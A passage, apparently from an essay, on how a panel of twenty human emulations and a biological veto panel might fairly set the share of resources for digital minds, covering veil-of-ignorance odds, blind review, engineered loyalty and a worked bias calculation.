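She would also have to decide how likely she was to be each kind of being, and that choice could determine the result. If she imagined an equal chance of being anyone alive, in a world with eight billion biological humans and only twenty emulations, she would have a one in 400 million chance of being digital and would hardly consider digital minds. If she included eight trillion future digital minds, she would have a 99.9 per cent chance of being digital and might give them nearly everything. But whether those trillions ever existed would depend partly on her verdict, so she could not work out the odds before reaching it.

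Huang and colleagues describe an experiment from the 2019 paper in which 735 people considered a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Some imagined they had a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, and others a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Those who imagined they were probably pedestrians were more willing to sacrifice the passenger.

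Even people who accept the same odds may choose differently. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever produced the most welfare overall. Participants in the ventilator study shifted towards saving the most years of life, while those in the harvesting game shifted away from collecting the most trees. Harsanyi's approach would lead the panel to favour digital minds that gain a lot from very few resources, while Rawls's might lead it to favour biological humans who would starve on a digital mind's income.

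The operators could also, without deceiving anyone, hide who wrote each argument from the people who judge it. The biological panel could read a mix of essays by emulations and biological humans without knowing who wrote which. This would not make the emulations less biased, but it would stop readers from dismissing an argument because an emulation had made it. It would not work for an essay that revealed its author to be an emulation, for example by describing how it feels to be paused.

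### Making emulations loyal to humans

Operators who worried that emulations would become loyal to digital minds might try to edit the emulations' brains so that they always put biological humans first. Shulman and Bostrom are unsure whether it is permissible to engineer even new digital minds to consent to privileges for existing humans.

Shulman and Bostrom compare designing a digital mind's preferences with how people shape their children. Parents teach children to respect their families and institutions, but many people would object to genetically engineering an embryo to have a particular loyalty, because this would bypass the child's own mind and will. Shulman and Bostrom see two reasons why engineering loyalty might be more acceptable in digital minds. First, someone who builds a mind from scratch has to give it some preferences, since it has no natural ones. Second, a designed mind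 might avoid the inner conflict of an engineered child, who could make excessive sacrifices out of guilt at disappointing her parents.

These reasons are much weaker for an emulation. Her donor's preferences are an obvious default, and the operators can leave them unchanged. She also has the rest of her donor's personality, so an artificial loyalty to biological humans might conflict with her sense of justice or her friendship with the other nineteen members.

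Her agreement would not settle the matter. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give AIs particular motives, but they warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. They also say we should try not to create minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

Editing would also make the verdict less informative. If the panel would otherwise be 5 points too generous to digital lives and the edit lowered its answer by 8 points, the answer would be 3 points too low. The operators would have to know the correct answer already to make an edit of the right size.

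A gentler option is to let a donor ask that her emulation keep her existing affections. Bostrom and Shulman list lasting commitments among the possible benefits of editing minds, but also warn about edits that remove the wish to undo them. An emulation who could never love her grandchildren less might also be unable to see that she was favouring them unfairly.

### An arrangement for the twenty donors

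For the twenty-donor panel, the emulations' stake would probably have the least influence if they had a guaranteed future, a biological panel had a veto, and the donors' earlier answers were on record. The guarantee gives the emulations less reason to favour themselves. The veto limits what they can do if they favour digital lives anyway, and the record helps the biological panel decide when to use it. The veil exercise is easy enough to add, preferably with several sets of odds to show how much the answer depends on them. Taking digital minds off the agenda would not work here, because the panel's only question is about them.

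The donors and the biological panel should agree on the rules before the scan, including what happens if they deadlock. In discussing AI systems that could settle factual disputes, Bostrom and Shulman argue that people who are confident they are right have reason to support a neutral process before anyone knows whose views it will favour. The same reasoning applies to the donors and the panel, because neither would yet know what the emulations will conclude.

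A rough calculation shows what the combination might achieve. Suppose an unbiased panel would give digital lives 40 per cent, and the emulations' stake adds 5 points, 2 from concern for their own future and 3 from loyalty to other digital minds. A guarantee they consider 80 per cent reliable would remove 1.6 of the 2 points that come from concern for their own future, leaving them at 43.4. If the biological panel's stake lowered its figure to 35 and the two sides met halfway, the verdict would be 39.2. That is close to 40 only because their biases nearly cancel out and neither side has the better bargaining position. If a deadlock would leave digital lives with nothing, the emulations might have to settle for something much closer to 35.

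The two panels could also limit the damage from any remaining bias by dividing only the resources that people and emulations will need over the next few decades and leaving the rest of the universe for later. Minds designed from scratch might exist by then and could take part in that decision. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the wish to reverse them.
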